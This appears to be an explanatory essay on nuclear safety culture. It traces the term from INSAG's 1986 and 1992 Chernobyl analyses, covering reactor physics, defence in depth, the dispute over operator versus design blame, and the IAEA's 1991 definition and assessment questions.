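# Safety culture in the nuclear industry, from Chernobyl to INPO and the US regulator

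## Reactors, regulators and the idea of organizational culture

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives safety when other goals, such as output or cost, compete with it. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets international nuclear safety standards, introduced the term in a 1986 report on the accident at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Other hazardous industries, including railways, have since adopted the term but have not agreed on one definition. The British rail safety body RSSB collects several in *What is safety culture?*, including "the way we do things around here".

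Plant owners and regulators have spent the forty years since Chernobyl trying to define safety culture, assess it and act on it. Readers need a little physics and some idea of who is responsible for a plant's safety to understand this work.

### How a reactor makes heat, and what happens when it stops

A nuclear power station makes steam to turn a turbine, as a coal station does, but its heat comes from splitting uranium atoms. The Department of Energy's *NUCLEAR 101* (2025) describes the usual layout in the United States, which has 94 of the world's 400 or so commercial reactors. Small ceramic pellets of uranium sit inside sealed metal tubes called fuel rods. More than 200 rods make up a bundle and a couple of hundred bundles make up the core, so a large reactor can hold about 40,000 rods. The core sits in water inside a reactor vessel. In about a third of US reactors, this water boils in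 the vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In the rest, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and its heat turns water in a separate circuit into steam.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, explains the physics of fission in a training manual, *The Fission Process and Heat Production*. When a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing a tiny amount of heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Power holds steady when each split leads, on average, to one more.

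Operators adjust that balance with control rods, which contain material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing the rods into the core lowers the power, and pulling them out raises it. The water also helps sustain the reaction, because it slows the neutrons down and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. If the water in a US reactor overheats or turns to steam, it slows fewer neutrons and the reaction weakens. When conditions approach an operating limit, automatic equipment drives the control rods into the core within two to four seconds. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a scram, or a trip.

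A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and warm it as they decay. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still gives off 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown. That falls to about 20 megawatts within the first hour and 10 within the first day, then declines much more slowly over weeks and months. In a large plant, as the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) points out, one per cent of full power is 30 megawatts, roughly what ten thousand electric kettles draw.

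Operators cannot turn off decay heat, so the fuel needs constant cooling. The metal tubes around the fuel normally run at about 340°C. According to the NRC, they can suffer damage above about 980°C, and engineers expect significant fuel damage if temperatures stay above about 1,200°C. Even after a reactor shuts down as designed, its fuel can melt if the cooling stops. Used fuel still needs cooling after workers remove it from the reactor. Much of a plant's safety therefore depends on backup pumps, valves and power supplies that stand idle most of the time.

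### Defence in depth

Reactor designers assume that any single safeguard may fail, so they rely on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, each able to catch what an earlier one missed. French and German armies of the First World War had earlier used the phrase for systems of trenches that ran far back from the front line, as the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock recounts in *Defense in Depth*. Engineers at the Second World War plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense". In 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, applied the phrase "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

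The usual modern version of defence in depth has five levels. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), the expert group that advises the IAEA's head, set them out in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) also has five.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
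| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control systems, monitoring, inspection |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than the design assumed | Extra equipment and trained improvisation by staff |
| 5 | Protect people nearby after a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

The first four levels protect a series of physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world: the fuel pellets, the metal tubes, the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's water, and the containment structure around them. Engineers also install spares, such as several pumps where one would do (NRC, 2016), and keep them separate so that one fault cannot disable them all. INSAG warned that having several defences does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

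People can undo this separation without changing the design. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps with separate motors, pipes and power supplies, but one crew services both. If the crew habitually cuts tests short and signs them off anyway, both pumps may be out of order. Nobody will notice until the plant needs them, because it runs normally without them. INSAG therefore listed safety culture, along with quality assurance and conservative assumptions, among the things that all five levels require.

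It is harder to establish how much difference culture makes. A literature survey on the NRC's website suggests that culture may matter most for latent errors, which are faults hidden in a complex, well-defended system. The survey also found that belief in culture's importance was stronger than the nuclear evidence supported. Data linking management and culture to safe operation were easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Engineers calculate the odds of reactor accidents by combining the failure rates of individual parts, but INSAG acknowledged in 1996 that the influence of safety culture is difficult to express in such calculations.

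### Who answers for a plant's safety

Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the licensee, the company licensed to run a plant, has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. The national regulator, which in the United States is the NRC, oversees the licensee and must be independent of it. The IAEA publishes standards that governments may adopt, but it leaves regulation to them. US plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, to evaluate one another in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), was formed in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, which had shown operators that an accident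 at one plant affects all the others, according to WANO's *Our history*.

The licensee's staff, rather than any outside body, run the plant and decide each day which alarms to investigate and which repairs can wait. Written rules cover many of these decisions but cannot cover them all. Where no rule applies, what staff do depends largely on what their colleagues have taught them to regard as normal.

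### Organizational culture

INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) defines organizational culture as the basic assumptions that a group developed while solving its problems. These assumptions worked well enough that the group came to consider them valid and now teaches them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think, act and feel. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) had already given the same definition. The wording closely follows a formal definition by Edgar Schein, a professor of management at MIT, in "Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture," an article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*.

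In a trade where mistakes show up quickly, experience weeds out bad assumptions. But serious reactor accidents are so rare that a careless habit can work "well enough" for years, and new staff will learn it from people who have good reason to believe in it. INPO argues that a nuclear station needs a healthy safety culture as well as a healthy organizational culture because of the technology's particular hazards, such as decay heat.

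Two imaginary plants, A and B, have the same reactor, instruments and rulebook. Each has four pressure gauges along a cooling pipe, and one morning, at both plants, one gauge reads slightly lower than the others. Under the rulebook, a plant may keep running as long as three gauges agree, and staff must "evaluate" the odd one.

At plant A, the shift supervisor remembers that this gauge drifted two years ago and only needed recalibrating. She writes "known drift" in the log and schedules recalibration for the next refuelling shutdown, seven months away. At plant B, the supervisor treats the reading as true until someone shows it is false. He sends a technician out with a portable meter that afternoon and asks whether a blockage or a leak could lower the pressure at that one spot.

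Both supervisors have followed the procedure. But a trainee in plant A's control room has learned to ask whether an odd reading has happened before, while a trainee at plant B has learned to ask what must be wrong with the pipe if the gauge is right. Neither lesson is in the rulebook, and in a few years each trainee will be teaching it to others.

But a whole plant may not share one set of assumptions. In November 2003 Schein spoke to the chief executives at INPO's annual conference, and he spent much of his talk on four groups inside a plant (Schein, 2003, *Keeping the Edge*). Engineers, he said, would like to design people out of the system. He recalled two Boeing engineers who remarked, as their flight was landing, that the pilots were a waste because the computer was landing the plane. Hourly workers trust their experience on the job, and when time is short they may follow their own safety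 standard instead of the official one. Operators care most about teamwork, open communication and training. Executives have to look after the money. Schein said that each group already had a safety culture and that the executives' task was to align the four.

Schein was blunter a decade later. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), a paper for an IAEA meeting, he doubted that one could attribute a single set of safety assumptions to an entire organization. INPO, however, places whole stations on a continuum from weaker to healthier. This lets managers track changes from year to year, but averaging across a station can hide problems in a single department.

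### Inferring culture from behaviour and records

Because nobody can observe an assumption, *Safety Culture* (1991), the report in which INSAG first defined the term in full, proposed that assessors test underlying attitudes by looking at what they can see, such as practices and working conditions. INSAG expected resistance, predicting that everyone in the business would read a description of good safety culture and reply that they did all this already.

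Schein separated culture into what a visitor can see, what people say they value, and what they take for granted. He told executives that a visitor might find one nuclear plant informal and another formal without learning what the difference meant. Asking people what they value helps only so far, because their answers, though mostly sincere, often disagree with actual practice. His usual example was a company that praises teamwork but pays and promotes people individually. Schein thought that when stated values and practice conflict, practice is the better guide to what people assume.

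Questionnaires have a similar weakness. In his 2014 paper Schein argued that most surveys of culture capture only selected elements of it, usually how employees feel about their organization. He preferred to interview groups, and described how a colleague does it. The colleague asks workers to name some important rules, then asks whether it is ever all right to break one and, when they give an example, why. In one example from New York, workers had taken off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing, whereas a record of the violation alone would have suggested carelessness.

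The records of the two imaginary plants would be no easier to interpret. An inspector reading plant A's log would see that staff noticed a reading, evaluated it as the rulebook asks and scheduled a repair. The plant would appear to be in good order, and if the gauge really has drifted, it is, at least on this point. In that case, a technician at plant B will have taken an afternoon to reach the same conclusion.

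If the pipe fails in the fifth month, the entry "known drift" will be among the first things investigators quote, and it will look like complacency. INPO's case for the importance of culture also relies on hindsight. Its 2012 document reviews Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the severe damage found in 2002 on the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. INPO concludes that problems developed gradually in these events, often because of the plant's culture, and that people who recognized and challenged them could have prevented the events or made them less severe. That is plausible, but INPO chose these cases because something had gone wrong, and it did not compare them with plants that had the same habits and no accident. An assessor therefore cannot learn from the review how often a log entry like plant A's comes before a failure and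 how often it only means that a gauge needs recalibrating.

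## Chernobyl: how the IAEA's analysis produced the term, 1986 to 1992

Early on 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power plant exploded during a test of its emergency electricity supply. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in 203 people, 31 plant workers and emergency responders died within months, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people. The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, published two analyses of the accident. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, mainly blamed the operators and urged every nuclear plant to create a "safety culture". *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, moved much of the blame to the reactor's designers and the Soviet regulator but kept the term.

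INSAG-7 includes two Soviet reports as annexes. A commission under the engineer Nikolai Steinberg (Shteynberg in the IAEA's spelling) wrote one for the Soviet nuclear regulator in 1991. A group of experts under Armen Abagyan, who headed a nuclear research institute, wrote the other. Most of the detail about the reactor's faults comes from Steinberg's commission.

### A reactor that sped up as its water boiled

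Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. The fuel sat in about 1,660 vertical tubes that ran through a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 across. Pumps pushed water up the tubes, where it boiled.

In an RBMK the graphite slows the neutrons, while in a US reactor water does. The water in an RBMK affects the neutrons mainly by absorbing them. When some of it turns to steam, more neutrons are free to split uranium, which produces more heat and then more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say that such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

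Hotter fuel has the opposite effect, because it captures more neutrons without splitting. At full power this damping effect was stronger than the steam effect, and the reactor was stable. Below about a fifth of full power, according to INSAG's 1986 figures, the steam effect was stronger. A small change in heat also changed the volume of steam most at low power.

The size of the effect also mattered. Less than 1 per cent of neutrons emerge seconds late, from the decaying fragments of split atoms. The chain reaction depends on them, which gives operators and machines time to control it. If a disturbance adds more to the reaction than these late neutrons contribute, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. The designers had calculated that losing the cooling water would at first add about twice the late neutrons' contribution, and that the reactor would then shut itself down. According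 to Steinberg's commission, calculations from 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave five times that contribution and no shutdown.

Operators relied on 211 rods to stop the reactor, and most of these had a flaw. A length of graphite about 4.5 metres long, which popular accounts call a graphite tip, hung below the part that absorbed neutrons. It kept water out of the channel when the absorber was raised. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. As the rod started down again, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom of the channel. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there grew stronger for a few seconds, which engineers call a positive scram. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in, compared with two to four seconds in a US reactor.

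The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Soviet engineers expressed this as an equivalent number of rods, called the operating reactivity margin. Research after the accident, cited by the commission, showed that a scram strongly reduced the reaction when the margin was about 30 rods, but increased it for the first eight seconds when the margin was seven.

### The night of the test

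The test was meant to help keep the pumps running if the plant lost its outside electricity. The backup diesel generators would need 40 to 50 seconds to start, and the designers wanted a turbine that was still spinning down to power the pumps until then. A trial at Unit 3 in 1982 had failed, and staff ran further trials with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without such a trial. Staff regarded the test as electrical work with no bearing on reactor safety, and electrical specialists led it.

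Operators began lowering the power at about one in the morning on 25 April. By early afternoon the reactor was at half power, and at 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. Then the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait. The reactor ran at half power until after 23:00, still without its emergency cooling.

The plan called for a test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. At 00:28, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell to about 30 megawatts. Xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, was building up and slowing the reaction, so the operators had to pull out more control rods to raise the power. By about 01:00 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had drawn up the test programme, was in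 the control room and decided that this was enough for the test.

Staff then started two more pumps, so all eight were running. At 01:22:30 a plant computer recorded the state of the reactor on magnetic tape. Engineers at another plant later worked out from the tape that the margin was down to eight rods. The operating rules required a shutdown at 15.

At 01:23:04 the staff shut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. Four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and a little more water turned to steam. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within about three seconds alarms showed that the power had passed 530 megawatts and was climbing fast. The Soviet experts calculated that it reached 100 times full power within another second or so. Fuel broke into fragments and flashed the surrounding water into steam, which lifted the reactor's cover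 plate, a slab of at least 1,000 tonnes, and tore the fuel tubes apart. The control rods jammed about halfway down. A second explosion, two or three seconds after the first, threw out burning-hot fuel and graphite.

Accounts of the last ten seconds differ. In INSAG-1, the power begins to rise at about 01:23:30, and the shift foreman orders the shutdown ten seconds later, when it is already too late. Steinberg's commission found no rise in power before the shutdown button was pressed and could not establish why anyone had pressed it. Dyatlov recalled in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that the room was calm and that the staff wanted to shut down because the work was done. Steinberg gave the same reason in a later interview with the same magazine. If they are right, the shutdown itself started the power surge.

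INSAG was more cautious in 1992. It wrote that nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge, although the descending control rods were probably decisive. It also thought the question mattered less than it seemed, because the reactor had always had a defect that could have destroyed it.

### INSAG's first account

INSAG wrote its first report in a week, from 30 August to 5 September 1986. The week before, more than 500 experts from 62 countries had met in Vienna to hear Soviet scientists describe the accident. INSAG relied on the documents the Soviet delegation had brought and on what its members said in discussion. It found their account plausible and did not look for alternatives. Much of its information about the last few minutes before the explosion came from Soviet computer models. INSAG acknowledged this and warned that it would be surprising if the report proved correct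 in every detail.

The Soviet delegation acknowledged some weaknesses in the design, though the initial Soviet account left out the positive scram. Two days before the meeting, experts who had read the delegation's report spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times, which published their views in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. They considered human error the overriding cause, but said that the steam effect had turned a series of blunders into a catastrophe. Some suspected that Soviet planners had knowingly given up some safety to save on fuel.

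INSAG also criticized the design in 1986. It noted that Chernobyl's automatic systems had not acted soon enough, and it recommended making plants as invulnerable to operator error as possible. But it called errors and violations of procedure the major factors, wrote of a "series of wilful violations", and attributed them to the staff's attitudes. Unit 4 had been the most successful reactor of its type, and INSAG thought the staff were overconfident after its trouble-free running and determined to finish the test.

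INSAG placed the root cause in the "human element" and drew lessons for reactors of every type. Operators needed better training, including on simulators that could imitate severe accidents. Utilities needed internal and external audits to prevent complacency. Everyone at a plant had to stay aware of the possible consequences of departing from procedure, and one senior person needed full authority over safety. INSAG then introduced the new term, saying that formal procedures had to be supplemented by a "nuclear safety culture", which it called a reinforcement process for use alongside disciplinary measures.

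INSAG published its definition of "safety culture" in 1991, in INSAG-4, although many later texts credit it to the 1986 report, INSAG-1. INSAG-1 only hints at a meaning. In one passage, INSAG hoped for an atmosphere in which staff would see tedious safety practices as a benefit rather than a hindrance. In another, it said that people need encouragement for good work as well as discipline, and that the best methods might differ between national cultures. A reader in 1986 could reasonably have taken "safety culture" to mean a way of getting operators to follow the rules willingly.

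In 1992 INSAG wrote that it had coined the phrase "safety culture" in its first report. It gave no evidence of having searched for earlier uses, and both words are common enough that somebody may have combined them before. INSAG's role in spreading the phrase is easier to establish, because the report went to the IAEA's member governments at a special session of their General Conference in September 1986.

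### How the first account came apart

Doubts about the first account began in late 1986, when some analysts found that the steam effect alone did not easily reproduce the surge in the Soviet data. They looked for a second mechanism, and the first public descriptions of the positive scram followed, apparently in Western studies. Soviet experts acknowledged it at another Vienna conference in 1987.

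On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, a researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wrote to his director that the core's design, not the operators, had caused the accident. The institute examined 13 possible explanations that year, and only the one involving the rods fitted the recorded data. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the same institute prepared the report for Vienna, and that he still did not understand why the people who first knew the facts had presented a different version.

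Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl before he joined the Soviet regulator. In 1989 he persuaded its chairman to reopen the case. The reactor's design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the recorded data, so his commission got the Soviet Supreme Court's permission to use the evidence from the criminal investigation. The papers were radioactive, and the court kept them in a separate room.

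With the commission's report in hand, INSAG went back over its charges against the operators.

| What INSAG alleged in 1986 | What INSAG-7 and its annexes report |
|---|---|
| Staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though INSAG thought there should have been one |
| An operator's error caused the fall to 30 megawatts | The cause is unknown, and recent reports suggested no error as such |
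| Staff broke procedure by disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorize this and did, and it played no part in the accident |
| Staff blocked a scram, triggered by the loss of both turbines, that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and the scram might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| Staff broke the rules by running the extra pumps | No rule forbade eight pumps, though the flow through some exceeded its limit |
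| Staff disabled the scram for low water in the steam drums | A second setting, at a lower water level, stayed in service |
| Staff ran with too few rods in the core | They did, but nobody had told them that this could turn a scram into a surge |

Steinberg's commission still found that the operators had breached the operating documents in four ways. It was stricter than INSAG about the disconnection of the emergency cooling, because one procedure allowed it and another did not. Only one of the four breaches, the shortage of rods, contributed to the explosion.

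Soviet experts told INSAG about the 700-megawatt rule orally in the week after the Vienna meeting, and INSAG printed it as fact. Dyatlov later explained in Nuclear Engineering International that he had chosen the number himself when he drafted the test programme. He had expected the staff to check some large steam valves first, which needed a lot of power, and he kept the same level for the next step so that they would not have to wait for the power to fall. The real procedures instructed staff to reduce the reactor's power to 200 to 300 megawatts after certain grid disturbances, with no limit on how long it could stay there. The commission calculated that about an hour after such a disturbance the margin could have fallen below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut down the reactor might then have caused the same accident without anyone having broken a rule.

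### From the control room to the designers

The investigators also found that the reactor's designers had received several warnings. In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The ministry in charge officially blamed a badly made fuel tube, but a commission of its own experts concluded the following year that the reactor needed a faster emergency shutdown. The Chernobyl operators never learned what had happened at Leningrad.

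In late 1983, engineers measured the positive scram while starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4. The chief design organization informed every plant with an RBMK and announced that it would limit the number of rods operators could pull out completely, but it never did. INSAG wrote that many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The commission thought the changes experts had proposed at the time might have prevented the accident.

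The reactor had two protection settings for low water in its steam drums: a sensitive one for low power and a looser one for high power. The designers chose not to make the switch between them automatic, because the water level also fell when emergency systems that only reduced the power were at work, and an automatic switch would then have shut the reactor down completely. Instead, an operator had to turn a key when an alarm sounded. The commission found similar reasoning elsewhere in the design. When the designers had to choose between a shutdown and continued output, they tended to favour output and trust the operator to make up for the missing protection.

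Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. A strong regulator might have objected, but in 1975 the committee approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth units. By the commission's count, the design violated at least nine articles of Soviet safety regulations. The safety report listed none of these violations, so nobody devised measures to compensate for them.

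The commission used INSAG's new term to describe all this. It argued that designers, ministries and regulators had lacked a safety culture as much as the plant's staff had, and that only a country without an adequate one could have operated such a reactor. INSAG-7 agreed, and attributed the accident to deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. INSAG had addressed its 1986 call for a safety culture to operating plants, but by 1992 the term covered everyone whose decisions could affect a reactor.

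### Dyatlov's objection

The IAEA's catalogue entry for *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) describes a shift of emphasis from the operators to the rods and safety systems. INSAG still criticized the staff, writing that it was not retracting INSAG-1 and that critical actions of the operators had been "most ill judged".

It gave several reasons. When the power would not return to the planned level, the staff changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think, although the reactor was in a state that nobody had analysed. They had pulled so many control rods so far out that a scram would have been too slow even with well-designed rods. They had left the emergency cooling disconnected for about 11 hours, which did no harm that night but suggested to INSAG that they took such protections lightly. They had also let water enter the core close to its boiling point, where a small disturbance could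 produce a lot of steam.

Dyatlov rejected nearly all of this. He had a large personal stake, having suffered burns over 35 per cent of his body and a very high dose of radiation, then served almost four years in prison for his part in the accident. In his Nuclear Engineering International article, he argued that INSAG was bound by its first report and had continued to act as a prosecutor. He accepted that his staff had overlooked the fall in the margin from 15 rods to eight, but pointed out that no instrument showed it. INSAG conceded much the same. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Dyatlov also estimated that the seven missing rods had increased the steam effect by only about a twentieth, but this leaves out their effect on the scram, which was much larger by the commission's figures.

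He also disputed the point about boiling. Faster pumping does bring warmer water to the core, he wrote, but it also raises the pressure there and therefore the boiling point. By his figures, the water that night began to boil only near the top of the core. His main complaint was that operators could not be expected to compensate for design errors nobody had told them about, and that a reactor meeting its own design rules would have survived everything they did.

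The commission's findings support him on cause and also show how few options the staff had by then. In 1986 INSAG wrote that the operators had a printout in front of them showing too few rods and should have shut the reactor down at once. According to the commission, nobody in the control room had that figure, because engineers calculated it after the accident. The commission also believed, subject to further study, that any use of the scram from about half past midnight would have damaged the core. If so, shutting the reactor down as INSAG advised would have meant pressing the same button, with much the same result.

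INSAG's criticism of the decision to continue is better supported. The power had collapsed for reasons the staff did not understand, and they went ahead with a test whose starting conditions no longer matched the plan. No rule forbade operating at 200 megawatts, but a cautious crew might still have asked why the plan specified 700, although they would have found that the figure meant very little.

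Another detail in Dyatlov's article counts against the industry more than the crew. He wrote that after earlier scrams, operators had sometimes seen alarms for high and fast-rising power. The alarms made no sense during a shutdown, so staff blamed faulty signals. In hindsight, he believed the rods had caused real surges. The commission likewise blamed the ministry that ran the plants for never demanding a thorough investigation of such signals. This was the same mistake as the "known drift" log entry at imaginary plant A, but it happened at a number of real reactors over several years.

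Steinberg has criticized how the human-error account persisted after it was corrected. He told Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG had unwillingly helped to spread misinformation in 1986. The accident had worldwide attention then, and rule violations are easier to understand than reactor physics. INSAG-7 came out years later and circulated mainly among specialists. Steinberg led the inquiry that overturned the first account, so he is not a neutral judge of it either. But Abagyan's group, which included the reactor's designers, reached conclusions that he considers essentially the same as his own.

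### Did the term lose its foundation?

INSAG first called for a safety culture because it believed that operators had deliberately broken a series of rules. By 1992, when it published INSAG-7, it knew that some of those rules had never existed and that procedures had permitted several of the operators' actions. These corrections did not badly weaken the case for safety culture, because the case did not depend on the operators having been reckless.

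The new evidence nevertheless fits the idea of safety culture better than the old, because Soviet documents show organizations weighing safety against output. Designers measured a defect in the emergency shutdown system, wrote to every plant about it, and left it in place for more than two years. This is stronger evidence than guesses about the night shift's state of mind. It also agrees with a study by Soviet psychologists, who found that Chernobyl's staff were no better or worse than those at other nuclear plants, so the problem was not peculiar to the people in that control room.

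INSAG used one term for two different diagnoses. It said the plant lacked a safety culture when the operators seemed to be at fault, and that the whole industry lacked one when the designers seemed to be. An explanation that fits either case is hard to disprove, and INSAG did not say what finding would have counted against it.

Steinberg gives a more specific, economic explanation for what the designers did. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas, and its factories could not make enough of the heavy steel vessels that another type of reactor needed. They could easily make the parts for an RBMK. The commission's history of the site supports him. Planners compared three designs for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and cost, but chose it because the equipment was available. The regulator was also inside the designers' own ministry.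 Given all this, it is not obvious how much shared values and habits add to the explanation. They may have made it easier to forget the warning from Ignalina, but secrecy or a production target would have done so too, and we cannot separate these causes from a single accident in one country.

The repairs after the accident were largely physical. Engineers put about 80 extra absorbers into each core, used richer fuel to weaken the steam effect, removed the column of water beneath the rods, and added emergency rods that could act in two and a half seconds. Operators also had to keep the equivalent of at least 30 rods in the core instead of 15. The Soviet authorities announced the main measures within a month and a half of the explosion. Steinberg's commission took that speed as a sign that the designers had understood before the accident what the reactor's dangers were and how to reduce them.

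## The IAEA's 1991 definition and its questions for judging a plant

By the end of the 1980s many writers on nuclear safety were using the term "safety culture", but they had not agreed on its meaning. INSAG had tried to explain it in 1988 in INSAG-3, a report on basic safety principles, which referred to the "personal dedication and accountability" of everyone whose work affects a plant's safety and to "an all pervading safety thinking". In response, readers asked for a definition clear enough to check whether a particular plant's safety culture was effective.

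The IAEA published INSAG-4, INSAG's report on safety culture, in February 1991. INSAG acknowledged that there was no consensus on what the term meant and that earlier studies had not fully explored it. It wanted to turn "a convenient phrase into a concept of practical value" and wrote mainly for senior managers.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures, "as an overriding priority", that safety problems at a nuclear plant get the "attention warranted by their significance".

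INSAG used the phrase "characteristics and attitudes" because it saw safety culture as partly a matter of structure. INSAG-3 had dealt mostly with dedication and habits of thought, but in 1991 INSAG also included lines of authority, staffing, budgets and rewards. A conscientious technician can do little for safety if the plant has too few people to do the work without rushing.

The definition makes both "organizations and individuals" responsible for safety culture. Management has to build a framework of policies and working practices, and staff have to respond to it and use it. An assessor who follows the definition can therefore fault a board of directors as well as an operator.

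"Overriding priority" is the strongest phrase in the definition, and INSAG did not use it consistently. In one passage it wanted every licensee to declare that safety has "the utmost priority", ahead of production and schedules if necessary. In another it asked only that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives". Taken literally, an overriding priority would keep every reactor shut down, since running one always carries some risk, but INSAG accepted that some risk was inevitable.

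The last phrase, "the attention warranted by their significance", makes the priority workable, because staff need not treat a broken lamp in the car park like a leaking pipe. But somebody has to judge how significant a problem is, and the definition contains no criteria for doing so. The supervisors at imaginary plants A and B each gave the odd gauge reading the attention they thought it deserved. The Soviet designers may also have thought they gave the positive scram effect the attention it deserved.

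INSAG also defined safety culture by its result: a plant has one only if safety problems get the attention they deserve. In everyday use, every organization has a culture, good or bad. INSAG's definition suited its aim of promoting safety culture, but it invites circular explanations. After an accident, it is usually easy to find a problem that got too little attention, and the plant then had a poor safety culture by definition, whatever the staff's attitudes were.

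### What INSAG asked of policy makers, managers and staff

INSAG set out its requirements at three levels. It wrote them in the present tense, as though everyone already met them, and explained that it was describing the conditions it wanted to promote.

At the policy level, governments pass the laws and fund the regulator, and each organization's leaders set its safety policy. INSAG wanted large organizations to have an internal unit that examines safety practices and reports to senior management. It also wanted competent people from outside the normal chain of command to review those practices regularly, without appearing to be looking for someone to blame.

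Managers turn policy into working conditions. They define each person's duties so that every task is assigned to someone, and check that people do the work as defined. They make sure training covers the consequences of mistakes as well as the steps of a procedure. INSAG also asked managers not to base incentives on output alone. They should treat errors mainly as something to learn from and reserve discipline for repeated failings or gross negligence, because staff who fear punishment may hide their mistakes.

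INSAG considered the response of individuals especially important and divided it into a questioning attitude, a "rigorous and prudent approach", and communication. Someone with a questioning attitude runs through 11 questions before starting a job that affects safety, such as whether anything about it is unusual and what could go wrong. A trained person answers most of them automatically on a routine job but has to think them through on an unfamiliar one. A rigorous and prudent worker follows procedures, takes no shortcuts, and stops to think when a problem arises. Communication includes recording results, even routine ones, and passing information to others.

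Two of these demands can conflict, because a worker who questions everything will sometimes question the procedure. INSAG did not say in general terms which should take priority, but it suggested asking operators what they would do if they found a step in a procedure that they thought was wrong.

### Testing attitudes by their visible signs

INSAG thought that assessors could judge attitudes such as dedication by visible signs, because these attitudes "lead naturally to tangible manifestations". It recommended looking at the working environment managers create, what staff say and do, and the plant's safety record. The record includes the number of unplanned shutdowns, the backlog of repairs, and how long safety systems have been out of service. INSAG also thought it was important to look at how thoroughly a plant reviews its own mishaps.

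INSAG presented no data to show that these signs result from attitudes, and it warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them "mechanically". If that can happen, a plant can have complete logbooks and regular safety meetings without the attitudes that are supposed to produce them. Missing records therefore strongly suggest that something is wrong, but tidy records are weaker evidence that attitudes are good.

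The appendix to INSAG-4 contains 143 numbered entries, many with more than one question. Of these entries, 105 are about the organization that runs the plant. INSAG grouped the entries by organization and topic and left users to decide what would count as evidence. The eight questions below, reworded and regrouped, require four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Question | What an assessor might examine |
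|---|---|---|
| Documents | Do annual appraisals have a section on attitude to safety? | Completed appraisal forms |
| Documents | Has attitude to safety helped decide whether anyone became a manager? | Records of promotions and refusals |
| Interviews | What would operators do if a step in a procedure looked wrong? | Answers from several operators, interviewed separately |
| Interviews | Can staff describe recent violations of operating limits and what was done to prevent a repeat? | Their accounts, compared with the event reports |
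| Observation | Are senior shift supervisors interested in problems, or only in schedules? | What supervisors ask about on their rounds |
| Observation | Is the plant tidy, and does it leak steam or oil? | The plant itself, on a walk round |
| Plant data | Is the number of unresolved defects and temporary modifications rising? | Several years of maintenance figures |
| Plant data | How often does production interfere with scheduled training? | Training schedules and attendance records |

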